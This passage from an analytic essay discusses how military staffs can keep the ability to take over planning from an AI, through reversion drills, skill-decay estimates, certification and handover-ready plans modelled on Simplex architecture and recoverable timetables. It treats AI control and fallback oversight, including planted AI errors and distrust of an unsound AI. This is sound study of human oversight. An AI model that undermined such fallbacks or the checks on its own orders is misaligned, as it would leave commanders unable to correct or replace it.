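A commander who had seen only the clean drill would think both headquarters equally ready.

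To start a drill realistically, controllers can let the AI run a simulated campaign for two or three days while the staff supervises it as usual. They then withdraw the AI at an awkward moment, such as when a battalion is halfway across a river and its fuel trucks are an hour behind. They should also leave some unresolved problems, such as an order that never reached its unit, an enemy decoy, or a battalion still following instructions that the AI has replaced. The simulation records where everything really is, which the controllers need for scoring.

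This takes days and a lot of preparation. An easier method is to record one such campaign and have other staffs take over at the point when the AI is withdrawn. But those officers will not have followed the operation, so their task will be closer to replacing a headquarters that the enemy has destroyed. The commander will learn little about how well they keep track of an operation while supervising their own AI.

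Clean scenarios are still useful for beginners, who would learn little from a takeover they did not know how to manage. Similarly, according to the Office of Inspector General, Airbus's training plan for the A350 airliner devoted the first simulator session to flying by hand, so that pilots would learn to control the aircraft before they used its automation.

### Scoring the drill

Time to first order runs from the moment the AI fails, or starts giving planted errors, until the last unit acknowledges a holding order. It therefore includes the hours a commander spends deciding whether to stop using the AI. Controllers should also record when the full plan reaches the units.

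Speed matters only if it helps a staff meet the deadline. Suppose a holding order is needed within seven hours. One staff sends it after two hours with four battalions in the wrong place on its map, while another takes four hours and has every position right. Both meet the deadline, so the first staff's extra speed doesn't make up for its mistakes. A combined score could hide this, so it is better to report speed and accuracy separately.

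To measure errors in the officers' picture of the situation, controllers stop the simulation without warning and cover the screens. Each section chief then writes down where the battalions are, how much fuel they have, what orders they are following and what the enemy seems to be doing. Controllers compare the answers with the simulation's record and count the errors large enough to change the plan. They should do this once when the AI is withdrawn, to see how closely the officers had been following the operation, and again when the holding order goes out, to see how much they have recovered.

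Workability is harder to score, because an operation may have several good plans. Officers from another headquarters could first check the plan for definite faults, such as a march that needs more fuel than the battalion has or two brigades scheduled to cross the same bridge at the same hour. They could then test the plan in a wargame against a team acting as the enemy. They are less likely to mark it down for its origin if they receive it without names and mixed with plans made using AI. The AI's plan shouldn't be the standard for scoring, since a different plan may be just as good and the AI may be wrong.

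Observers might also note how often officers question one another's figures. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A staff that has worked with AI for a year may have lost the habit of discussion, and observers who checked only the final order would miss this if the order happened to be right.

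### How often to practise

Suppose that *t* months after the last practice, the share of a skill that a staff retains is e^(−*t*/*τ*). The constant *τ* (tau) is the time after which about 37 per cent remains. To keep the share above *r*, the staff must practise again before

*t* = *τ* ln(1/*r*).

For 80 per cent, ln(1/0.8) is about 0.22, so the longest safe interval is 0.22*τ*. If *τ* is 12 months, that is 2.7 months.

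| Share of skill to keep | Longest interval | If *τ* is 6 months | If *τ* is 12 months | If *τ* is 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11*τ* | 0.6 months | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 80% | 0.22*τ* | 1.3 months | 2.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 70% | 0.36*τ* | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 8.6 months |

The exponential form and the figure of 12 months are both assumptions. Under the formula, a staff loses the same proportion of its remaining skill every month, and each drill restores its full skill. Other curves give very different intervals. If half of the skill never fades and the other half decays with a *τ* of 12 months, the interval for 80 per cent grows to about six months. If the loss is steepest at first, the interval can shrink to three weeks, as it does for the curve (1 + *t*)^(−0.39), with *t* in months. That curve also leaves 37 per cent after a year, so a service that tested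 its staffs only at the beginning and end of a year could not distinguish it from the exponential.

To find the right curve, a service would need to test staffs after different gaps in practice, for example by assigning similar headquarters to gaps of one, three, six and 12 months and comparing their scores. Testing one staff repeatedly wouldn't work, because every test is also practice.

Turnover shortens the interval further. If a third of the officers leave each year and their replacements can't plan unaided, departures alone reduce the staff's skill with a *τ* of about 30 months. Combined with forgetting at a *τ* of 12 months, this gives a *τ* of about 8.5 months and cuts the interval from 2.7 months to 1.9. Even 1.9 months is optimistic, because one drill won't teach a newcomer to plan.

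Different skills will also fade at different rates. The pilots in Casner's study kept their hand-eye skills much better than their navigation skills, and a staff might remember the format of an order long after it had stopped noticing bad fuel reports. Drills should be frequent enough to maintain the necessary skill that fades fastest, even if the headquarters practises only that skill each time.

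The FAA warns airlines against manual-flying quotas that have no scientific basis, such as ten hours a month. Until somebody measures *τ*, a rule of one drill every 2.7 months would be the same kind of quota. The figure is a starting point, and a headquarters whose scores keep falling between drills should practise more often.

### Programmes in other fields

Airlines have the longest experience of trying to preserve a skill they have automated. In January 2013 the FAA issued an alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so. Of the nine airlines its auditors visited, two discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. One allowed hand-flying only in "low-threat" environments, but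 its senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. A headquarters that allows drills only when the workload is light may likewise find that it rarely holds them.

The FAA also added manual exercises to required training, including flying arrivals by hand and dealing with unreliable airspeed readings, a fault that most of Casner's pilots failed to handle. In its 2017 alert it asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, and left the decision on each flight to the captain. In 2020 the Department of Transportation sought approval for an anonymous survey of airlines to learn how they had responded to the alert. It said that airlines do not share their policies publicly and that it had found no other source.

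Later figures do not suggest much manual flying. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from the United Nations' aviation agency, puts manual flying at an average of less than five minutes of total flight time in a sample of three large airlines. We can't tell whether the alerts had any effect without a comparable figure from before them. European guidance has stayed cautious. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a June 2025 bulletin recommends that pilots assess the risks before flying by hand.

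None of this measures whether pilots who follow the guidance become better at flying by hand, and relying on their own opinion would be risky. In a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, which the Office of Inspector General cites, 80 per cent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they were tested on basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 across manoeuvres, below the 4 required by the FAA's standard. Either they practised less than they said, or their practice did not include what the test required.

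The US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s. It restored the course in 2015, mainly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellite system that had replaced this method. The method works as a fallback only if officers can still find their position accurately at sea some years after the course. The Navy can easily check this by comparing their answers with the satellite position.

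Celestial navigation is much simpler than planning. It has a fixed sequence and one right answer, and a single officer can do it. A short course and occasional practice might preserve that skill, but a headquarters might learn little from this about how to preserve judgment.

At US Army training centres, command posts often keep a paper map with transparent overlays as a backup for their digital displays. This is closer to a reversion drill, because officers have to keep track of a moving operation while an opposing force tries to disrupt it. But a map on the wall shows only that the command post has adopted the backup. To test whether it works, controllers could switch off the displays, photograph the map and count the units that are more than a kilometre out of place. They would also have to check whether the staff could plan from the map, since a staff can keep an accurate map and still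 write a poor order.

Hospitals rehearse for the loss of their electronic records by switching to paper forms and printed medication lists. They may be the best place to learn whether drills work, because real outages happen often enough to study. A researcher could compare hospitals that had drilled recently with those that had not, measuring how quickly they processed urgent laboratory tests during an outage and how many medication errors they made. The comparison would have to account for how well each hospital is run, since well-run hospitals probably hold more drills and also make fewer mistakes.

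Most hospital fallback drills mainly test whether people can move information without computers, because doctors who lose the record system can still diagnose patients as before. A military staff that loses its AI must do this too, but it must also resume the thinking that the AI had been doing.

| Programme | Evidence that organisations adopted it | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flying by airline pilots | Alerts and compulsory exercises, with uneven practice among airlines | Test scores before and after, compared with similar pilots who practise less |
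| Celestial navigation in the US Navy | The Naval Academy teaches it again | Accuracy of positions found at sea, years after the course |
| Paper maps in Army command posts | Units keep them as a backup | Errors on the map, and workable orders made from it |
| Hospital outage exercises | Hospitals rehearse with paper forms | Delays and errors in real outages, with and without recent drills |

The case for drills in military staffs therefore rests mostly on the general finding that people keep cognitive skills by using them. The existing programmes are better evidence about how to administer drills. In the airline industry, for example, a regulator encouraged practice for years without knowing how much of it took place.

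### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A headquarters may have a written plan for officers to take over if the AI fails, even though nobody has checked whether they can. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this a fictional fallback. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes about British banks and other financial firms, which must show regulators that their important services can survive serious disruption. He argues that human oversight counts as protection only if the human alternative is staffed, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

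One of his invented examples is a firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a call centre that could handle them all. Seeing the call centre half idle, the firm may gradually cut it until it is too small to replace the assistant, though no single cut looks like a decision to give up the fallback. Advocates of smaller staffs could lead a headquarters to cut its staff in the same way.

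Shelby would classify a service whose manual process has deteriorated as having no fallback, even if the firm's records list one. He also warns that AI can keep producing answers on time while their accuracy steadily declines, so firms should decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. This supports planting errors in some drills instead of always switching the AI off. However, his framework is a proposal, and he presents no data on whether firms that follow it cope better.

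A higher headquarters can't rely on its staffs' own claims that they can plan without AI, because every staff has an incentive to say it can. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses the same problem among professional firms such as auditors and translators. When every firm can produce a good report with AI, a client can't tell from the report which firms still have people able to catch the AI's mistakes. A firm could prove that it has such people by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. Skilled people let fewer mistakes through, so the promise would cost their firm less, and a firm without them would find it too expensive to copy.

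The promise is worth no more than the firm can pay, and an insurer can raise that limit. Bauer shows that this only helps clients tell firms apart if the insurer inspects the firm's training logs, drills and staffing. In his model, the range of contracts over which a certificate can separate skilled from unskilled firms is proportional to at most

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is what the insurer can pay, *λ* is the insurer's surcharge and *q* is the probability that its inspection reveals the firm's true skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that *W* is 1 million, *K* is 10 million and *λ* is 0.2. An insurer that never inspects leaves the total at 1 million, and doubling its capital changes nothing. One whose inspections succeed half the time raises the total to 7 million.

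An army can use the inspection but not the promise of compensation, because a division can't compensate anyone for a lost battle. A general who signs a certificate after only reading the fallback plan adds rank but no information, much as an insurer that never inspects adds only capital. An inspector who runs an unannounced drill adds information, and the higher headquarters needs no further guarantee because it can read the results itself. This is an inference from an economic theory that nobody has tested on military staffs.

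A single drill marked pass or fail can mislead inspectors, even if it is well run. Suppose the standard is to produce a workable plan in 80 per cent of drills. A staff that does so in only 50 per cent will still pass a single drill half the time. If inspectors require four passes out of four, they will reject 94 per cent of such staffs, but also 59 per cent of those that just meet the standard. Inspectors learn much more from each drill if they count the errors in positions, timings and fuel.

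A certificate also has to expire, because the people who earned it move on. If a third of the staff leave each year, about 18 per cent of them will have gone after six months. The certificate should record who took part, what the controllers withdrew and whether the staff began from a clean scenario or a campaign already under way. A change of commander or chief planner, or a large cut in posts, would be a good reason to retest early.

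### The cost in training time

A headquarters that holds five drills a year stays within the 2.7-month interval. If each drill lasts 36 hours, and each officer works half of that and spends another six hours on preparation and review, a drill takes 24 hours of each officer's time. Five drills take 120 hours, or nearly 7 per cent of a working year of 1,800 hours. All of these working times are invented. The drills also take up the time of controllers, assessors and an enemy team.

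The headquarters could instead hold one full drill and four short ones. In a short drill, the staff would only take stock of its units and issue a holding order. If each short drill takes five hours including the review, the total falls to 44 hours, or about 2.4 per cent of the year. But the officers would make a complete plan without AI only once a year. With a *τ* of 12 months, they would have lost almost two-thirds of that skill by the next full drill. This schedule therefore suits a headquarters that also does some parallel planning, which maintains the officers' planning skill while the short drills test the takeover.

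Those drill hours leave less time for learning to use the AI, and many officers still have a lot to learn. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) describes a new 48-hour elective at the US Army's staff college, in which students learn how language models work and build AI agents for their next units. Nearly two-thirds of the 130 students had little or no experience of using AI in operations. Five full drills would take as long as two and a half of these courses.

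The better use of the time depends on how much each kind of training still has to offer. Suppose a year's drills make the staff's unaided plans 20 points better, as in the earlier comparison of practised and unpractised staffs, while the same hours of AI training make its AI-assisted plans *g* points better. If the AI is unavailable for a share *u* of planning cycles, drills are worth more when 20*u* exceeds *g*(1 − *u*), which means when

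*u* > *g*/(*g* + 20).

Officers who are new to the AI might gain five points from training with it, in which case drills would be worth more only if the AI were unavailable in over a fifth of cycles. Once the officers use it well and more training would add just one point, the threshold drops to about one cycle in 21. It therefore makes sense to teach officers to use the AI competently and then shift the hours to drills, provided they learned to plan without it earlier in their careers. The calculation gives every point equal weight, so a commander who fears losing a whole division in one failure should start the drills sooner.

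The two kinds of training also overlap. An officer who has spent a night finding out which orders relied on a planted error knows more about how the AI fails, and will probably check its next plan more carefully. The elective's instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. If students spent a few hours of that course finishing an operation after the AI had failed, they would get both kinds of training.

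## Contingency plans that people understand but that perform worse

Drills improve what a staff can do after it loses its AI. A headquarters can also make the staff's job easier in advance, either by preparing a contingency plan in case the staff has to abandon the main plan, or by insisting on a handover-ready plan, a main plan restricted so that human planners could continue it from any point.

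Officers have to keep a contingency plan current, which takes time, but the operation itself runs as the AI planned it. A main plan restricted so that staff can take it over needs little upkeep, but it gives up some performance every day, whether or not the AI ever fails. For soldiers in the field, that means slower advances and perhaps more casualties.

### Keeping a contingency plan current

A simple contingency plan stays usable longer than a better but more complex one because it depends on fewer facts. In the earlier example, the plan depended on ten facts, and the chance that all ten would still be true after a day was only 9 per cent. A cruder plan might depend on only three: the southern bridge is standing, the road behind it is open and one battalion is free to cover a withdrawal. At the same rate of change, the chance that all three are still true after a day is about 48 per cent.

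In a hypothetical example, two officers each spend an hour every six hours checking and correcting the cruder plan. That takes eight officer-hours a day, or 240 over a 30-day campaign, the same as making one complete plan by hand in the parallel planning example. A headquarters that already keeps running estimates by hand would need fewer hours, and one that wanted five contingency plans would need several times as many.

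A contingency plan can be up to date and still useless if the main plan has put the force in a position from which the contingency plan cannot be carried out. Suppose the contingency plan is to withdraw over the southern bridge, and on the second day the AI orders engineers to blow up that bridge to protect the division's flank. The order may be excellent for the main plan, but once the bridge is destroyed, the division cannot withdraw over it, however often the staff update the contingency plan.

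The staff can guard against this by listing the contingency plan's start conditions and checking each of the AI's orders against them before sending it. If an order would break a condition, the commander can change the order, find another contingency plan first, or knowingly go without one. Changing the order may make the operation perform worse, so even a contingency plan can restrict the main plan.

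### Germany's eastern deployment plan

Before the First World War, the German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and intended to defeat France quickly before turning east. It also had a plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, for sending the main force against Russia, but Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the chief of the General Staff, cancelled it in 1913. Oliver Stein writes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2021) that the cancellation in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without fighting France first.

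On 1 August 1914 a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told Moltke to deploy the whole army in the east. In *Erinnerungen*, Moltke (1922) recalled answering that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of a million men. He said that preparing it took a full year of laborious work and that nobody could change it once it was fixed. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," the Kaiser replied, referring to the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870.

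Moltke did offer a compromise in which the army would complete its deployment as planned and could then move forces of any size to the east. Late that evening the Kaiser showed him a telegram in which the British king said he knew of no such guarantee, and the western plan went ahead.

Moltke wrote this account while ill and without notes, and warned that it might contain errors. He meant it only for his wife, who published it after his death to defend his reputation. It is therefore better evidence of how he justified himself than of what the army could have done.

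Barbara Tuchman argued in 1962 that the General Staff could have altered the deployment, because its files held an alternative plan that it had revised every year until 1913. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that quotes her, adds that General Hermann von Staab, who ran the army's railways, later disputed Moltke's claim in a book describing a plan for such a situation. The site is weak evidence for what Staab showed, and an old railway plan may not have suited the army of 1914. But German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* gives 2 August as the first day of mobilisation. The main deployment had hardly begun, so the lack of a current plan was probably a bigger obstacle than the position of the troops.

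Historians also disagree about who was responsible. In the 1950s Gerhard Ritter saw a fateful conflict between German statecraft and the soldiers' planning. Stein replies that the political leaders had explicitly approved the operational planning and so accepted the military's authority over it. Terence Zuber disputes the usual view that German planning was rigid, arguing that the plans of Moltke's predecessor, Schlieffen, were completely flexible and basically defensive. Many historians reject this, and Stein concludes that the fixation on a detailed plan left Germany inflexible.

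Moltke saw little point in planning for a war against Russia alone. He wrote that he had never believed France would stay neutral in such a war, and that marching east with a mobilised France behind the German army would have been a catastrophe. If he was right, the eastern plan would have been a bad choice even if it had been kept up to date. But cancelling it also took the choice away from the Kaiser, who judged the situation differently. A staff that drops a contingency plan to save work should therefore tell the commander which options will no longer be available.

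The case shows a limit to what skill can achieve, although it did not involve AI and the eastern plan was not a simpler version of the western one. The General Staff was full of experienced planners, yet its chief said they could not produce the eastern plan in a day. A division can plan a withdrawal in hours, but a service that might have to redeploy an entire army without its AI needs a prepared plan as well as capable officers.

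### When a handover-ready plan is worth its price

Suppose the AI offers two main plans. Plan A is worth 100 points if the AI stays available throughout and 20 if people have to take over. Plan B is handover-ready, and is worth 90 with the AI and 60 after a takeover. (All the scores are invented.) If *q* is the probability of a takeover, the average results are

plan A: 100(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 100 − 80*q*,

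plan B: 90(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 90 − 30*q*.

Plan B is better when 50*q* is greater than 10, which means when *q* exceeds 0.2. More generally, if a restriction costs *c* points while the AI works and gains *b* points after a takeover, it is worthwhile when

*q* > *c*/(*c* + *b*).

The gain *b* depends on the staff. In the table, the plans' values with the AI stay at 100 and 90, and only how well the staff can use the plans without it changes.

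| Staff | Plan A after a takeover | Plan B after a takeover | Plan B is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can barely plan | 5 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Out of practice | 10 | 35 | 0.29 |
| As in the example | 20 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Well practised | 60 | 75 | 0.40 |
| As good as the AI | 100 | 90 | Never |

A handover-ready plan helps a moderately skilled staff most, because officers who can barely plan fail to use the options it leaves them, and excellent officers can make plan A work anyway. A service therefore can't use such plans as a substitute for training.

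The choice of plan also depends on the length of the campaign. If the chance of losing the AI is 1 per cent a day, the chance of a takeover is about 10 per cent over ten days and 26 per cent over 30. On these figures, plan A is better for the short campaign and plan B for the long one.

Plan B also makes it easier to abandon an AI that the commander distrusts. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is unsound, and suppose an unsound AI would reduce the result to zero under either plan. Under plan A, continuing averages 100(1 − *p*) points and stopping yields 20, so the commander should stop only when *p* exceeds 0.8. Under plan B, the threshold is one third. At *p* = 0.5, the commander with plan A keeps the AI and averages 50 points, while the one with plan B stops and gets 60. An enemy would also gain less from disabling the AI under plan B, since a takeover lowers the division's result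 by 30 points rather than 80.

A headquarters can decide on each restriction separately. Keeping a spare bridge near a crossing might lower performance by 2 points but improve the result of a takeover by 60, so it is worth doing if the chance of a takeover exceeds about 3 per cent. Slowing the later pursuit might lower performance by 8 points and improve the result of a takeover by 20, so it is worth doing only if that chance exceeds about 29 per cent. The staff could keep the spare bridge and let the AI run the pursuit freely.

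This calculation needs scores that nobody has for a real campaign. Engineers have built systems that make the same trade-off in fields where they can measure the results, and those systems show what form a restriction would have to take.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

In his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the University of Illinois computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to use software that is too complicated to verify. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the proposal as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

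In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove this about a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter any, and then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the job, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

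A plan or an aircraft's movement is harder to check than a sorted list, because the correct command may be unknown. The Simplex architecture therefore checks where a command would lead, and lets the complex controller issue it only if the simple controller could still regain control from the resulting state. Sha accepts any command that passes this test, even if nobody can say whether it is the best one.

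Suppose, for example, that a vehicle is approaching a wall and its simple controller can only brake, slowing the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed *v* it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so at 40 metres from the wall the complex controller may drive at up to 20 metres per second. If the brakes were half as strong, the limit would fall to about 14 metres per second. A weaker fallback forces the complex controller to be more cautious even on the great majority of journeys, when nothing fails.

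Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software that gives the best performance. Its secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the 747 and had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits in which the secondary one can fly it stably.

In the takeover example, the leading brigade had to halt by 13:00, and the two staffs needed four and ten hours to deliver a holding order. A Simplex rule would require the brigade always to have at least as much time left before its point of no return as the fallback staff needs to deliver that order. If the brigade got no more fuel, the AI could let it advance until 09:00 with the first staff as the fallback, but only until 03:00 with the second. Good running estimates would therefore let the brigade advance six hours longer, even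 if the AI never failed. The staff-skill table leaves out this benefit because its plan B is the same whichever staff has to take over.

The rule also makes human review easier. Officers may be unable to tell why the AI recommends crossing in the north, but they can check whether the brigade will still have fuel, a bridge and a free battalion afterwards. They need to do this without the AI and from reports they trust, because falsified fuel figures would make the check unreliable.

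A headquarters can't get Sha's guarantee, however. He requires proof that the simple component works, that it acts in time, and that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt it. In his examples, people are among the components that engineers cannot verify, such as a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump. In a headquarters, the human staff is the component that everyone has to rely on. Drills can estimate how often the staff succeeds but can't prove that it will. *R* is also uncertain, because the enemy may destroy the bridge that made a position recoverable.

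### Recoverable railway timetables

Simplex checks commands one at a time as the system runs, while railway planners have tried to build recovery into the plan from the start. *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications* (Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues, 2009) defines a plan as recovery-robust if planners can repair it with limited means in every likely scenario.

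Their method chooses a plan *x* together with a repair procedure *A*. It minimises the plan's cost *f*(*x*) on condition that

*A*(*x*, *s*) is workable in scenario *s*, for every *s* in *S*,

where *S* is the set of disturbances the planners want to survive, and *A* has to come from a list of permitted procedures. The list can limit what the repair may change and how much computing it may need. If it allows no changes at all, the plan has to work unaltered in every scenario, which Liebchen and colleagues call strict robustness.

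A strictly robust timetable is too slow to be practical for a railway. Suppose a train's journey has ten legs, and on any trip one of them may take up to five minutes longer than usual. A timetable that the train can always keep has to allow an extra five minutes on every leg, because nobody knows which one will be delayed, and that adds 50 minutes to the journey. If the planners accept arrivals up to five minutes late, they don't need to add any time. A single five-minute buffer halfway would also stop delays in the first half from spreading into the second.

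The repair procedures can be very simple. Finding the best response to delays as they occur is so difficult that a computer may not be able to compare two strategies in a reasonable time. Liebchen and colleagues suggest fixed waiting rules instead. For example, a local train waits up to seven minutes for another local train, and an express waits up to two minutes for a local one. Staff can apply such rules at once, and passengers can understand them. But the planners have to design the rules and the timetable together. If one local train waits seven minutes for another, its own passengers may miss the express unless the timetable includes a buffer at that connection.

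Liebchen and colleagues report a test on data from Palermo's central station, comparing the usual method of assigning trains to platforms with one that also minimised the largest total delay that could spread between trains. Both methods placed the same number of trains in each of seven periods of the day, but the second method's recoverable assignments reduced the spread of delay by between 14 and 35 per cent. In the best case, it fell from 591 minutes to 384.

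The improvement did not reduce the number of trains placed, because many assignments were equally good by the usual measure and some were easier to recover from. But computing time increased, from seven seconds to more than an hour for the morning peak. The delays are calculated from a model, so the test does not show what happened to passengers.

For a military plan, the scenarios would be the loss of the AI at each hour of the campaign, and the permitted repairs would be whatever this staff can do with its remaining tools in, say, eight hours. The AI would then look for the best plan that the staff could repair no matter when the AI was lost. This needs no estimate of *q*, so a commander who has no idea how likely a takeover is can still ask for the best plan that would leave at least 60 points after one.

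Liebchen and colleagues also let the planning stage pass on information that the repair stage would have no time to work out. An AI could do this by printing a daily list of the orders that the staff can still recall, with deadlines, and a draft holding order for each battalion. This printout would be very useful in an outage, but much less useful if the commander had stopped trusting the AI, because the AI wrote it.

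The railway method has a weakness that matters more in war. Liebchen and colleagues exclude large disruptions, saying that it is unreasonable to prepare for catastrophes in a published timetable. An enemy, unlike bad weather, may look for the gaps this leaves in a plan, and could attack the AI at exactly the hour when the planners judged a failure too unlikely to include.

### Chess programs built for a weaker partner

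Unlike railway repairs, which follow rules, taking over a campaign would require officers to use their own imperfect judgment. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied a closer problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. They built chess programs to play well even if a much weaker player might make the next move.

The strong program was a small version of Leela, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players. The version of Maia used most in the study imitates people rated 1100 on a popular chess site, roughly the 20th percentile.

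In the tag-team game, each side has a strong and a weak player. A coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it, and they may not consult each other. In the other game, called hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Hamade and colleagues built three programs to replace Leela as the strong partner:

- *Tree* searches ahead like a strong engine, but bases the search on Maia's idea of good moves.
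- *Expector* considers who might make the next two moves and picks the option with the best average result.
- *Attuned* is a copy of Leela that they trained further on 10,000 games played by Leela and Maia teams.

The table gives each program's share of the points against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, both sides had the same version of Maia as the weak partner.

| Program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
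|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | About 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | About 56% | 12.5% |

All three beat Leela when each had a weak partner, but lost heavily to it when they played alone. (The ordinary chess figures are for the tag-team versions.) The strong partner still has to play well, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5 per cent in the tag-team game.

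Expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance on each of its own moves, compared with Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Expector's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's, while its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner. If these differences stayed the same however often the weak partner moved, Expector's team would lose less than Leela's once that partner made more than a fifth of the moves. The differences probably would not stay the same, and the match with the invented threshold of 0.2 is a coincidence.

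Much of Expector's success came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A military staff cannot count on this, because an enemy with a working AI has no weak partner to trap. When Hamade and colleagues changed the program so that it only helped its own partner, its score fell to 57 per cent. When it only set traps, it scored 62.5 per cent. The 57 per cent score is therefore the better guide to the value of helping one's own side.

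The programs' results also depended on how closely their partner matched the one they were designed for. Tree designed for the 1100-rated Maia scored 41.5 per cent in the tag-team game when its partner was a version rated 1900. Programs designed for the stronger partner still beat Leela when they had the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs built for weak players take risks to set traps, and that better opponents do not fall for them. Expector also dropped to 44 per cent with a partner of about the same strength but a very different playing style.

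Tests with imitations of 23 individual players were more encouraging. Expector used a general model of players at roughly the right level and had a median score of 53.3 per cent, with a statistically clear win in 18 cases. A planning AI might likewise work well enough with a general model of what staff officers can do. A headquarters replaces about a third of its officers each year, so an AI tuned closely to one staff could become a poor partner for the next. Designing for a slightly better staff than the present one would repeat what worked in chess, but the stakes are higher because a staff too weak for the plan could lose a division.

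No people took part in these experiments, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as a natural next step. The strong partner in the tag-team game also returns every other move on average, while a staff that takes over a campaign may have to continue alone for days. It is much harder for an AI to leave a division in a position people can manage than for a program to leave its partner one easy move.

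### Does a plan people understand have to be worse?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people too readily assume a program must be less accurate if it is easier to understand. She wrote about programs used in high-stakes decisions, such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her best-known example is a set of three short rules that use only age, sex and the number of previous offences. The rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as a commercial system whose workings were secret.

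More generally, she argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She also warns against keeping a complicated model and explaining it afterwards, because a perfectly accurate explanation would have to reproduce the whole model. A staff that receives a smooth account of why its AI chose the northern crossing has the same problem, since the account may leave out the factor that decided the choice.

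The Palermo test supports this reasoning for a task other than prediction, since the planners found assignments that placed just as many trains and were easier to recover from. Before a headquarters accepts any loss of performance, it should therefore ask its AI for several plans of nearly equal value and check whether people could continue one of them.

Simple plans may also be better than the AI's scores suggest. Suppose an AI proposes one plan with 20 timed steps and another with eight, and each step has a 98 per cent chance of going right. Every step will go right 67 per cent of the time in the longer plan and 85 per cent in the shorter one. A simulation in which every convoy arrives on schedule would leave out this difference and overstate how much worse the simpler plan performs.

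The argument has limits when applied to planning. Rudin could compare two predictors on thousands of past cases with known answers, but a headquarters carries out one plan and never learns what the other would have achieved. Her claim is also strongest for data in which each item already has a clear meaning, such as a person's age, whereas a plan is a long sequence of actions against an opponent who reacts. A simple plan may also be easier for that opponent to guess.

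In chess, plans that were easier to understand did perform worse. Hamade and colleagues define a move as understandable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. When they trained a version of Attuned only on Leela's moves, it scored 36.5 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess, almost three times as much as the standard version. But in the tag-team game it scored only 52 per cent, compared with 55 for the standard version. They also doubt that every good chess move has a short explanation.

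That definition suits a military staff better than Rudin's. Officers may fully understand a plan and still be unable to continue it, because it needs 96 changes of orders a day. They may also be able to continue a plan without knowing why the AI chose it, provided the units have fuel, can reach each other and hold ground they can defend. Understanding a plan helps officers see when it has stopped working, but the restrictions should first ensure that the staff would have what they need to carry on.

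### Lives now against a failure that may never come

If plan B really does perform worse, and the lost 10 points mean casualties, then soldiers will die today to guard against a failure that may not happen. Suppose a takeover occurs in one campaign out of 20. Over 20 campaigns, plan B loses 10 points in 19 of them and gains 40 in the other, a net loss of 150. At that rate the objection is right, and restricting every plan would do more harm than good.

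This objection is weaker when a takeover is more likely. It is also weaker than the objection to carrying out an inferior plan for practice, because the people harmed here are mostly the people the plan protects, whose own division would be stranded if the AI failed. The harms and benefits still aren't shared equally. A slower attack may harm the leading battalion most, while the units behind it gain most from a safe line of retreat.

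Averages also don't show how bad the worst result is. Suppose a score of 20 points means losing the whole division. With a one in ten chance of a takeover, plan A averages 92 and plan B averages 87. But only plan A risks losing the division, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. A commander with several divisions might take that risk, but one whose only division is defending a capital probably should not.

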